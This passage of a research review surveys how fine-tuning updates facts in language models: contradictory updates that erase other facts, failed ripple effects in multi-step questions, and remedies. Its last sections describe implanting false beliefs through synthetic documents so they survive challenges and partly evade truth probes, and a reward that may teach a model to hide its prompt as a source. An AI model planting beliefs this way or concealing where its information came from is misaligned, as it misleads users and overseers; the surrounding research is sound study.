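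They then made 10,000 names that were realistic to different degrees. The drop was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of partly realistic names, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. It was larger for the kinds of names whose vectors in the model were closer to those of real cities before the training, as gradient overlap predicts.

Their mathematical account can be used to estimate what a contradiction adds. In its simplest form, it gives the same rule as for rewordings. A training step changes the scores for another question by the push on the trained question's scores, multiplied by the overlap between the two questions. A stored fact is lost when the accumulated changes exceed its margin, the lead of its correct answer over the runner-up.

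A contradiction makes the push larger. The push is $e_a - p$, where $e_a$ has a 1 at the new answer and $p$ lists the model's current probabilities. If the model spreads its probability over many answers, every number in $p$ is small, and the push has a length of about 1. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the old answer, the length is about 1.41, so each step disturbs other facts about 1.41 times as much as in the first case.

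Contradictory facts also needed twice as much training, so suppose the total disturbance was 2.8 times as large. If disturbances follow a bell curve and all the tracked facts have the same margin, losing 7% of them means the margin is about 1.5 standard deviations. The larger disturbance would then raise the loss to about 30%, but GPT-2 small lost 82%. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that stronger interference between individual facts can't explain the whole collapse.

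The tracked facts may also be lost because every contradictory example trains the model to stop giving an answer it recently memorised. This shared effect adds up across examples, while effects specific to single facts partly cancel. The model memorised the tracked facts in the same way, so weakening whatever recalls memorised answers would affect them too. This would also explain why GPT-2 XL lost tracked facts without learning the new answers, because fine-tuning lowers the probability of a confident old answer most strongly in its first steps.

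If this is right, the collapse should be smaller when the contradicted facts and the tracked facts both come from a model's original training. Clemente and colleagues' accuracy figures are not enough to test this prediction, or to tell whether the tracked facts were gone or would have returned after brief retraining, as facts about invented people did in Zheng and colleagues' study.

### Do large models lose facts in the same way?

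The clearest evidence of collapse comes from small, old models with planted facts. Large models seem to keep their general abilities. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers, and the model's MMLU score barely changed. Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-weight model, and its scores on general tests fell by only about two points.

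In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how a contradictory update affects other individual facts in four models, including the same Qwen3.6-27B. They built a network of 432,562 facts, in which two facts are one step apart if they share a person, place or thing. They then used LoRA to replace a true fact with a false one, such as making Lyon the capital of France, and asked about facts one to five steps away. To protect the model's existing knowledge, they also trained it on 400 ordinary facts from distant parts of the network and 100 other questions.

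Qwen3.5-2B lost 38% of the surrounding facts it had answered correctly before the update, Qwen3.5-9B lost 52%, Qwen3.6-27B lost 34% and Gemma-4-31B lost 21%. The models were more likely to lose facts whose answers appear in many other facts, such as "United States", than facts with obscure answers.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced 100 facts at once and asked about people and things the updates never mentioned. After 100 updates from CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B lost 90% of the facts it had known and Gemma-4-31B lost 77%. But after 100 updates from MQuAKE, Gemma lost only 9%. This gap suggests that the choice of facts or the details of training matter at least as much as the model's size.

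Both findings about Qwen3.6-27B can be true. A model that has become unreliable in its own words may still choose correctly on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU. The test that Zhang and colleagues used can overstate the loss of facts because it requires an exact match with an accepted name. A model that begins to answer "Paris, France" instead of "Paris" appears to have lost the fact.

The pattern of losses makes a general change in how the model answers plausible. In one set of tests on Qwen3.5-9B, the model lost 80% of known facts two steps from the change and 75% of those five steps away. Interference between related facts should fade faster with distance, whereas a new way of answering would affect facts at every distance about equally. Zhang and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage, but they don't report the scores. They also ran no updates with non-contradictory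 facts, so their results show that large models can lose many specific facts after a contradictory update, but not that the contradiction causes the loss.

### Finding contradictions before training

If contradictory facts do more damage, a developer has good reason to screen for them with Clemente and colleagues' detector. For each statement, the researchers run a forward pass to get the model's activations and a backward pass to get the gradients that training would use, without updating the weights. They summarise each layer's activations and gradients with seven statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the quartiles. A simple classifier then uses these statistics to label the statement as new, known or contradictory.

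The detector was right 94.7% of the time with the original GPT-2 small and 99.5% of the time with a version fine-tuned on the known facts. Guessing would score 33%. A variant that used only the model's output probabilities scored 98.3% and 97.8%, respectively, so the detector doesn't need access to gradients.

The new statements were easier to recognise than real news would be, because they used invented names such as "the Floating Academia of Zephyria". The classifier may have learned to spot strange names, but this can't account for most of its success. The three kinds of statement were equally common, so even if every error had been on a known or contradictory statement, the classifier would still have classified at least 92% of those correctly.

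If real contradictions are rare, most of the statements the detector flags could be harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming statements are contradictory and the detector misjudges 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the contradictions and also flag 495 harmless statements. These false alarms are acceptable if flagging a statement only means training on it more carefully. A developer could skip known facts, train normally on new ones and use resource-intensive safeguards only for flagged statements. Someone would still have to decide which contradictions to accept, since the detector would flag a false claim about the prime minister as readily as a true one.

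### What reduces the damage

The simplest safeguard is to mix known facts into the training data. In Pletenev and colleagues' tests, adding one known fact for each new one lowered the score for facts that became less reliable from 0.245 to 0.181 with ten new facts, but only from 0.195 to 0.191 with 500. Adding ten known facts for each new one made the score worse at four of the six batch sizes and also lowered MMLU. It reduced the damage at 3,000 new facts, but the model learned only 48% of them. Kaplan and colleagues' model lost 15 points even though it already knew half of its training facts.

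Replay reuses material from the model's earlier training. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, replaying the original biographies reduced the final damage and helped the model recover lost facts, but it didn't prevent the early drop. A developer who uses replay should therefore not stop training before the model has had time to recover. Replay is also harder when the developer doesn't have the model's original training data.

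Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model a set of known questions during training and penalise any change in its output probabilities. They tried this with 100 random questions and with 100 "popular" questions, whose answers appear in many other facts. The table gives the share of known facts lost after 100 contradictory updates.

| Model and updates | No protection | Random questions | Popular questions |
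|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, CounterFact | 89.9% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, CounterFact | 76.5% | 68.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MQuAKE | 89.7% | 48.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, MQuAKE | 9.3% | 35.1% | 6.2% |

Popular questions worked best every time, but on CounterFact the models still lost more than half of what they had known. In the last row, random questions nearly quadrupled the damage. This is hard to explain except as variation between training runs, so differences of a few points in this table may not mean much.

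Kaplan and colleagues had more success with a similar penalty, called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then penalised departures from the copy's output probabilities on the training questions. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes in the weights themselves helped much less, as did using LoRA. They argue that the damage depends on which answers a weight change favours, which can't be inferred from the size of the change.

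The self-distillation tests used facts the model did not know. With a contradictory update, the frozen copy would confidently give the old answer to the question being updated, so the penalty for departing from that copy would work against the update. A developer could apply the penalty only to other questions, as Zhang and colleagues do, or only to the relative probabilities of the remaining answers, as Jeong and colleagues do in KLOD.

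An option that takes less computation is to train only half of the weights. *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) freezes a randomly chosen half of the weight matrices in each round of training. Ordinary instruction training lowered Llama 2-7B's average score on three sets of factual questions from 22.9% to 14.7%. Training half of the weights lowered it only to 18.1%, avoiding about two-fifths of the drop, and took around 30% less time. The 13B model's score fell from 15.7% to 4.9% after full training and to 7.8% after half training. The larger model started below the smaller one, so these scores probably depend on answer style as well as knowledge.

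Hui and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions, not to replace facts. Clemente and colleagues' results are less encouraging for contradictory updates. When 1,000 of these updates were limited to 20,000 random neurons, only 24% of the tracked facts survived, compared with 18% when every weight could change. Replay also did better than half training when Hui and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks. Llama 2-7B-Chat's score on earlier tasks fell 10.2 points with full training and 5.6 points with half training, but rose 1.4 points with full training and replay.

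Which weights to freeze depends on what the training is for. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 93% of its known facts but learned 1% of the new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but not one who wants to update facts.

Clemente and colleagues propose avoiding the contradiction by keeping both facts with their dates, but they haven't tested this. A developer would train the model on compatible statements such as "Keir Starmer was prime minister in 2025" and "Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026". The question "Who is the prime minister?" contains no date, so its answer would still have to change from Starmer to Burnham. Dated facts could therefore reduce overwriting but not remove it. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 tracked facts, using dated statements in one group and plain replacements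 in another, would show whether the reduction is enough to prevent the collapse.

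## Do the consequences of the new fact change with it?

When Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, other answers changed too. 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's official residence, became Burnham's. ABC7 New York counts Burnham as the country's seventh leader in 10 years, so a model that has learned of only six is also out of date. Other answers should stay the same. For example, Starmer was still prime minister in 2025. Burnham had recently been mayor of Greater Manchester, so a model that still names him as mayor should stop, but it can't infer who the new mayor or the new chancellor is from "Andy Burnham is prime minister". The right reply to those questions may be "I don't know".

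A fine-tuned model often gives the new answer when asked directly but relies on the old one when a question requires another step of reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on false statements, including that gelato comes from Portugal. When Shi asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the model answered "Rome" instead of "Lisbon".

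### The first tests, in 2023

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that an edit should change. Its test set, RippleEdits, checks six things. The examples below follow from an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What the question tests | Example | Effect of the edit |
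|---|---|---|
| A logical rule | Carminowe's siblings | Should now include Prince |
| A step beyond the new answer | Professions of Prince's siblings | Should now include Carminowe's |
| A step before the subject | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Should now include Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Should now include Carminowe |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | Should stay true |
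| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | Should stay the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT, but not plain fine-tuning. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy on the consequences of the new facts was 38% to 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, beating ROME by 29 points with LLaMA.

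When models edited with ROME failed, they mostly declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer. They gave the original answer in 20% to 27% of cases, based on samples of 200 failures per model. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. Cohen and colleagues say that moving Rome to France should change the language spoken there, but people in a French Rome might well go on speaking Italian.

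In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) concentrated on questions that take several steps, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Answering it combines two facts, that the prime minister is Boris Johnson and that Johnson's wife is Carrie Johnson. If an update replaces Johnson with Rishi Sunak, the answer should become Sunak's wife. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if at least one reply was right. These are their results for GPT-J on counterfactual edits, with each question's edits made separately.

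| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-step questions correct | Correct when the model writes out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fine-tuning was weak, since it changed only one layer, limited how far the weights could move, and taught the model fewer than half of the new facts. But this explains only part of the model's low score, because it could recall every fact in the chain for 26.5% of the questions and still answered only 1.5% of them correctly.

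Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a later edit overrides a logically connected earlier one. For example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should then no longer give Jacques as Marie's husband. After fine-tuning, GPT-J ranked the newer fact above the older one in 99.6% of cases on their explicit test, but in only 4.2% on their implicit test, where the change has to carry over from one relation to the other.

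The second edit lowered the probability of the outdated fact by 97%, but the fact that should have replaced it was usually even less likely. This matters for F-Learning because it shows that suppressing an old statement doesn't by itself produce the consequences of the new one.

In another test, the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German. The model should then conclude that *Hamlet* was written in German. Fine-tuned GPT-J preferred German over French in 88.9% of cases on the implicit test. This may not reflect sound reasoning, because the edits also lowered the probability of the fact that connects them, that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, by 90%. The model may simply have favoured the answer it was trained on most recently.

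### Which consequences still fail

Newer tests show the same gap. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-J scored 47.6% on direct questions and 9.8% on multi-step ones after plain LoRA fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL scored 52.9% and 25.6%. Both models had again learned only about half of the new facts.

Shi's models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, so their failures come from using the facts rather than learning them. Shi also distinguishes questions whose answer is the new name from questions that need it only as an intermediate step. The answer to "Who leads the country that contains Manchester?" is "Andy Burnham", the same name that training made more likely. To answer "Who is married to the prime minister?", the model must recall Burnham and then his spouse.

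Plain fine-tuning scored 81% to 89% on two-step questions that ended in the new answer, but 30% on all three of Shi's models when the new answer was an intermediate step. Results on RippleEdits were similar, at 76% to 80% when the new answer came last and 26% to 30% when it was an intermediate step. Overall scores on MQuAKE can hide this problem because most of the questions may end in the new answer, as 241 of the 300 cases did in Shi's main test with Qwen2.5.

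The 30% should be compared with the unedited models' scores on the same questions. Using their original facts and without writing out their steps, those models answered only 51% to 54% correctly. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored higher in both cases but showed a similar gap, with 61% for its original facts and 38% for fine-tuned ones.

### Why training on one sentence leaves related answers alone

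Training on "The prime minister of the UK is Andy Burnham" also pushes the model towards answering "Burnham" to overlapping questions, including ones where that is wrong, such as "Who is married to the prime minister?" If the overlap is small, the model may still name Starmer's wife. Shi found both kinds of error. Depending on the model and method, 25% to 56% of the errors on the harder questions repeated the new answer. After learning that a band called The Fireballs came from England, the model named "England" as the head of state of the band's country.

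#### The intermediate answer inside the model

To answer the gelato question, the model has to turn the phrase "the country where gelato originated" into an internal vector that later computation can treat as Portugal. Shi compared this vector with the one the original model produces for a country's name in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Portugal". Fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5 to say the new answer, but the phrase's vector was closer to the new answer than to the old one for only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

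Shi then replaced the phrase's vector, at one layer, with the original model's vector for the new answer. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, where the starting accuracy depended on the training method. Inserting a vector for the old answer or something unrelated gave at most 20%. This is good evidence that the model could still perform the second step but lacked the right input for it. The same replacement in the unedited model gave 68%, so training had done some harm.

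Zhao and colleagues explain the failure differently. In GPT-2 Large, they traced which components help answer a two-step question, such as which language is associated with the company that made the game *Crysis 2*. Some components in the middle and late layers were active for this question but not for the single-step question about the company, so an edit aimed at the single fact can miss them. When they limited LoRA to the components used in the two-step question, multi-step accuracy rose from 24.1% to 50.4%, even though the training included no multi-step examples. However, they found those components with a prompt that chains the facts, so a developer would need to know in advance which consequence to trace.

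#### Reversed relations

A model that learns "The prime minister of the UK is Andy Burnham" may still fail to answer "What office does Andy Burnham hold?". Researchers call this the reversal curse. *OneEdit* (2024) reports that it affects knowledge editing too. The paper describes an editing system that checks each new fact against a database of linked facts.

If the reversed question overlaps very little with the trained sentence, training barely changes the model's answer to it. Even if they overlap a lot, training raises the score of "Burnham", whereas the correct answer to the reversed question depends on a higher score for "prime minister". Training on every word of the sentence doesn't help, because the model predicts words in order and "prime minister" comes before the name. The developer has to include a sentence that starts with "Burnham".

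### When the new fact is only in the prompt

A language model can try to work out the consequences of a statement in its prompt without first memorising it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* with yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing scores 50%. They tried GPT-4o, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

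| What the premise does | Example premise and question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes floods. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50%, and only slightly better after fine-tuning |
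| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause floods? | High, and near perfect with GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models factual also make the models less likely to accept false premises. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed premise. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is correct only when the premise changes the last step. They never learned to ignore irrelevant premises reliably, although a third of the examples contained one. When the researchers instead mixed questions with changed premises into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

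This conflict differs from the one in a contradictory update. In these experiments, the weights hold the old fact and the prompt holds the new one, and fine-tuning teaches a way of reasoning rather than the new fact. After a contradictory update, the weights may hold traces of both facts, and nothing in the prompt indicates which one applies. The results therefore don't show how F-Learning affects consequences. They are relevant to remedies that use a model with the new fact in its prompt as a teacher, because a teacher that rejects the premise will pass on the wrong conclusions.

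### Training on the consequences

The most direct remedy is to add the consequences to the training data. Deductive closure training (2024) has the model write statements that follow from a new text, checks them for consistency, and fine-tunes the model on those it judges correct. A distillation method (2023) trains a model that isn't shown the new information to match the predictions of a copy that has it in the prompt, so the training signal also includes whatever the copy infers from that information.

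Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, combine the two ideas. They present each new fact in a short story, such as one about McDonald's appointing a fictional chief executive, Robert Sterling. The model writes questions that require the new fact and something it already knows, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?". A copy with the story $c$ in its prompt answers each question $q$. The model being updated sees only the question most of the time and trains to reduce

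$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big),$$

which is zero when it gives every reply $r$ the same probability as the copy that has the story.

The experiment tested Qwen3-32B on realistic changes of officials, chief executives and headquarters, with fictional people replacing the real new ones. The table shows accuracy when the model gives only its final answer.

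| Training | Multi-step questions | Multi-step questions in unseen forms | Questions needing two or three new facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to direct questions | 86.5% | 80.2% | 36.5% | 88.4% |
| Distillation on direct questions | 88.7% | 85.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Distillation on multi-step questions | 93.8% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 90.4% |

On questions that needed several new facts, the full method scored 35 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Distillation on direct questions accounted for 26 of those points, so most of the gain came from learning from a copy of the model that had the story, rather than from practising consequences. On unseen question forms, the multi-step practice accounted for a larger share of the gain, 9 of the 14 points.

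Ordinary fine-tuning scores 86.5% here, which is surprisingly high compared with 30% on Shi's harder questions. This is probably largely because the people are fictional. The model had no information about Robert Sterling before fine-tuning, so few questions can use Sterling as a step towards a fact it had already learned. Most of the questions probably end in the new answer, and 86.5% is close to Shi's score on questions of that kind.

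Shi tested a version of this method, with about five self-generated questions per edit, on questions where the new answer is only an intermediate step. The comparison also includes CaKE, a 2025 method in which another language model writes practice questions for each edit.

| Accuracy when the new answer is an intermediate step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
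| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Distillation on self-generated questions | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Practice questions hardly helped on this test, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that CaKE raised GPT-J's multi-step accuracy from 9.8% to 56.3%. The two results are compatible because the GPT-J baseline had learned only half of the new facts, and CaKE taught the model many more. Shi also found that CaKE's gains came entirely from questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. Training on consequences may therefore teach mainly the consequences that a developer included.

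LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, uses no multi-step questions. Alongside ordinary fine-tuning, it trains a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" to produce the internal vector that the original model has for the new country's name. If $h$ is the phrase's vector at a chosen layer and $e$ is the target vector, the added loss is

$$\frac{\lVert h - e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

A second term keeps the same phrase unchanged for three other people. LEGIBLE worked about as well when the test question described the intermediate answer in words not used in training. In Qwen2.5, it also preserved 66% of known facts of the same type about other subjects, while plain fine-tuning preserved 42%.

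Most of these tests trained a separate LoRA update for each case. When Shi taught Llama-3-8B 20 facts at once about invented people, LEGIBLE scored 49% on two-step questions and plain fine-tuning scored 17%. The model scored 67% when the question named the intermediate answer, so LEGIBLE closed only part of the gap.

### Facts that were true at different times

None of the three test sets from 2023 checks whether an update destroys correct answers about the past. Zhong and colleagues built one part of MQuAKE from real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its questions cover only the situation after the change, so an updated model that named Sunak as prime minister in every year would lose no points.

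The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested questions with several correct answers, such as where James J. Lovelace was educated. They replaced one correct answer with a wrong one, then edited the model again to restore it, which should ideally return the model to its original state. With fine-tuned GPT-J, 96% to 97% of the other correct answers ended up less probable than before the two edits, although the measure counts even tiny drops. Using MEMIT to train on three correct answers together reduced that share to between 2% and 4%.

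The question "Who has been prime minister of the UK?" also has several correct answers, so the result suggests that training a model on Burnham alone could make it less likely to list Starmer. Teaching the dated facts together, as Clemente and colleagues propose, might prevent this.

Deleting an old answer under every wording removes nothing true if the answer was always wrong, such as "Namibia" for the capital of Namibia. But "Keir Starmer" is still the right answer to questions about who was UK prime minister in 2025. F-Learning trains its forgetting vector on an undated question, so subtracting the vector also weakens his name as an answer to dated questions where they overlap with the undated one.

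The earlier three-name example shows how this could happen. Suppose a question about 2025 starts with the same probabilities as the undated one, including 90% for Starmer and 2% for Burnham. The table shows the answers about 2025 after five training steps on "Andy Burnham", with and without the earlier forgetting step.

| Overlap between the two questions | Plain fine-tuning | Forgetting first |
|---|---|---|
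| 0.5 | Starmer 62%, Burnham 24% | Starmer 58%, Burnham 25% |
| 0.8 | Starmer 28%, Burnham 60% | Starmer 24%, Burnham 62% |

Most of the damage comes from learning the new answer, and forgetting the old one first makes it slightly worse. With the larger overlap, the model wrongly gives Burnham as the prime minister in 2025. Adding "Keir Starmer was prime minister in 2025" to the training data would make the correct answer more likely again, but subtracting Starmer's name would counteract this.

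Methods that update more of a fact's consequences could increase this risk. LEGIBLE trains the phrase "the prime minister of the UK" to stand for Burnham, and the same phrase appears in questions about 2025. Shi did not test dated questions. Researchers could check any of these methods by asking one dated question per fact, such as "Who was prime minister in 2025?", before the update, after any forgetting step and after the model has learned the new answer.

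## Does the model believe the new fact, and what happens if it does not?

A model may answer "Andy Burnham" because it treats the new fact as true, or only because training taught it to give that reply to that question. In the second case, it may still write a briefing that names Starmer as prime minister, or return to the old name when a user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measure this difference as belief depth, which they define as the extent to which a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents facts from its original training. This definition covers only behaviour and activations, so it leaves open whether a language model has a mind or believes things as people do.

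### Teaching a fact through thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains on many generated documents that describe a world in which the new fact is true, instead of on questions and answers. Slocum and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing that world, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then plan and write specific documents of each kind.
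3. Have a model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune a chat model with LoRA to predict all this text, leaving the tag out of the loss.

They used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web documents. They usually implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion weights. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

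The tag and the web pages are there to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. One model, which had learned false claims about the drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model learns to bring up the fact after the tag, which ordinary conversations don't contain. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text also weakens this bias in the model's activations, but affects its belief in the fact too.

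To find out what makes the method work, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts produced them. When all the documents were paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse when it had to apply the fact elsewhere. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a fact carries over better when the model learns it from varied wordings.

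How trustworthy the documents looked had little effect on belief. Models believed the new facts equally whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of each document, stating that it was synthetic text meant to make models believe something false, reduced belief only in the least plausible facts. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on chats whose instructions told it to pretend that the new fact was true, it went back to the old fact once they removed those instructions. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

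### Comparison with prompting and direct editing

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 facts, which they grouped by how plausible the model would find them.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
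| Subtle technical claim | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious claim | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of standing instructions meant to convince the model of the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit.

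Three tests measured whether the model used the fact. For one of the egregious claims, that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. In other tests, they challenged the fact by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, or having a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

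| Does the model use or keep the new fact? | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In practical tasks, consequences and estimates | Usually | Seldom | Usually |
| When told to doubt its training | Much less often | Seldom | Almost as often as before |
| When asked to criticise a text stating the fact | Much less often | Seldom | Usually |
| During a four-turn debate | Often gives it up | Seldom | Usually |

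The egregious claims were the main exception for synthetic documents. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each false claim in a multiple-choice question. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the claims. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted success much less well.

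Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers. Letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens hardly changed its belief, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In another test, where giving the false answer would have caused real harm, models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the subtle claims and the events from before the cutoff. A model told to pretend gave them up far more often.

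The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct editing. AlphaEdit replaces one short answer with another, and many parts of these stories were hard to put in that form. Its poor results are therefore weaker evidence about how it would handle a simple edit such as "The UK prime minister is Andy Burnham". The scores also exclude replies that the judge, another language model, found ambiguous. For events after the cutoff, the trained model declined to answer 20% of the time and the original model 50%, so a high score there covers only the replies that gave a definite answer.

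Højmark and Scheurer (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report more trouble in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it while doing a task. They got better results by dropping the tag, and sometimes the web pages too, and writing documents that resembled the intended task. These changes undo the precautions that keep a model from mentioning the fact where it doesn't belong, so a developer has to balance the risk of one failure against the other. Training on documents also made between 2% and 10% of one model's ordinary replies trail off into random text, although this almost never happened with another model.

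### Reading belief from activations

A truthfulness probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Given the activation vector $h$ at the end of a statement, it calculates

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from training the probe on statements already known to be true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements about what kind of thing something is, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. They then applied it to the implanted facts and counted a success when it labelled the new fact true and the old one false.

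Synthetic documents did well on this test except with the most egregious claims, but so did prompting. Models that had the fact only in their prompt represented it as true, yet often gave it up when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what a model treats as true in its current context rather than a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents for 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe detected none of the false events from after the training cutoff and missed three of the five from before it. It identified most of the other false facts, including those that contradicted basic science.

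The model may still believe a false fact that the probe detects. The generated documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have responded to how normal a claim looked. The 20 implanted true facts are a partial safeguard, because a probe that only recognised synthetic training would label them false too. When the probe was trained without these facts, it detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, but still none from after it.

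This may be less encouraging for updates than it looks, even though most news concerns events after a model's cutoff. Slocum and colleagues started from surprising real events and often wrote false versions in which little had changed, such as Assad staying in power, so the false versions were already plausible to the original model. Real news is more often the surprising version, and it may also have to replace an older answer the model has learned, as with Starmer.

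Slocum and colleagues describe their method as a partial success. Their tests don't show how it compares with F-Learning or plain fine-tuning on questions. However, the weak results from paraphrases suggest that a model trained on one question and answer would use the fact poorly.

### Accepting a fact from the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning usually needs a new training run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on facts left out of training.

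A reply counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's replies showed belief, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On two public sets of false facts, the share of replies showing belief also rose with the number of training facts, but it was lower throughout.

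Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The prompt-based model did nearly as well as these when it had to work out consequences or make estimates, but it abandoned the new fact more often when users objected. It was weak on events after the cutoff, which were the easiest facts to implant with documents. It had no stored knowledge of those events, so it tended to say that it got the fact from the prompt.

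Further training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised some scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model may just have learned not to mention the prompt.

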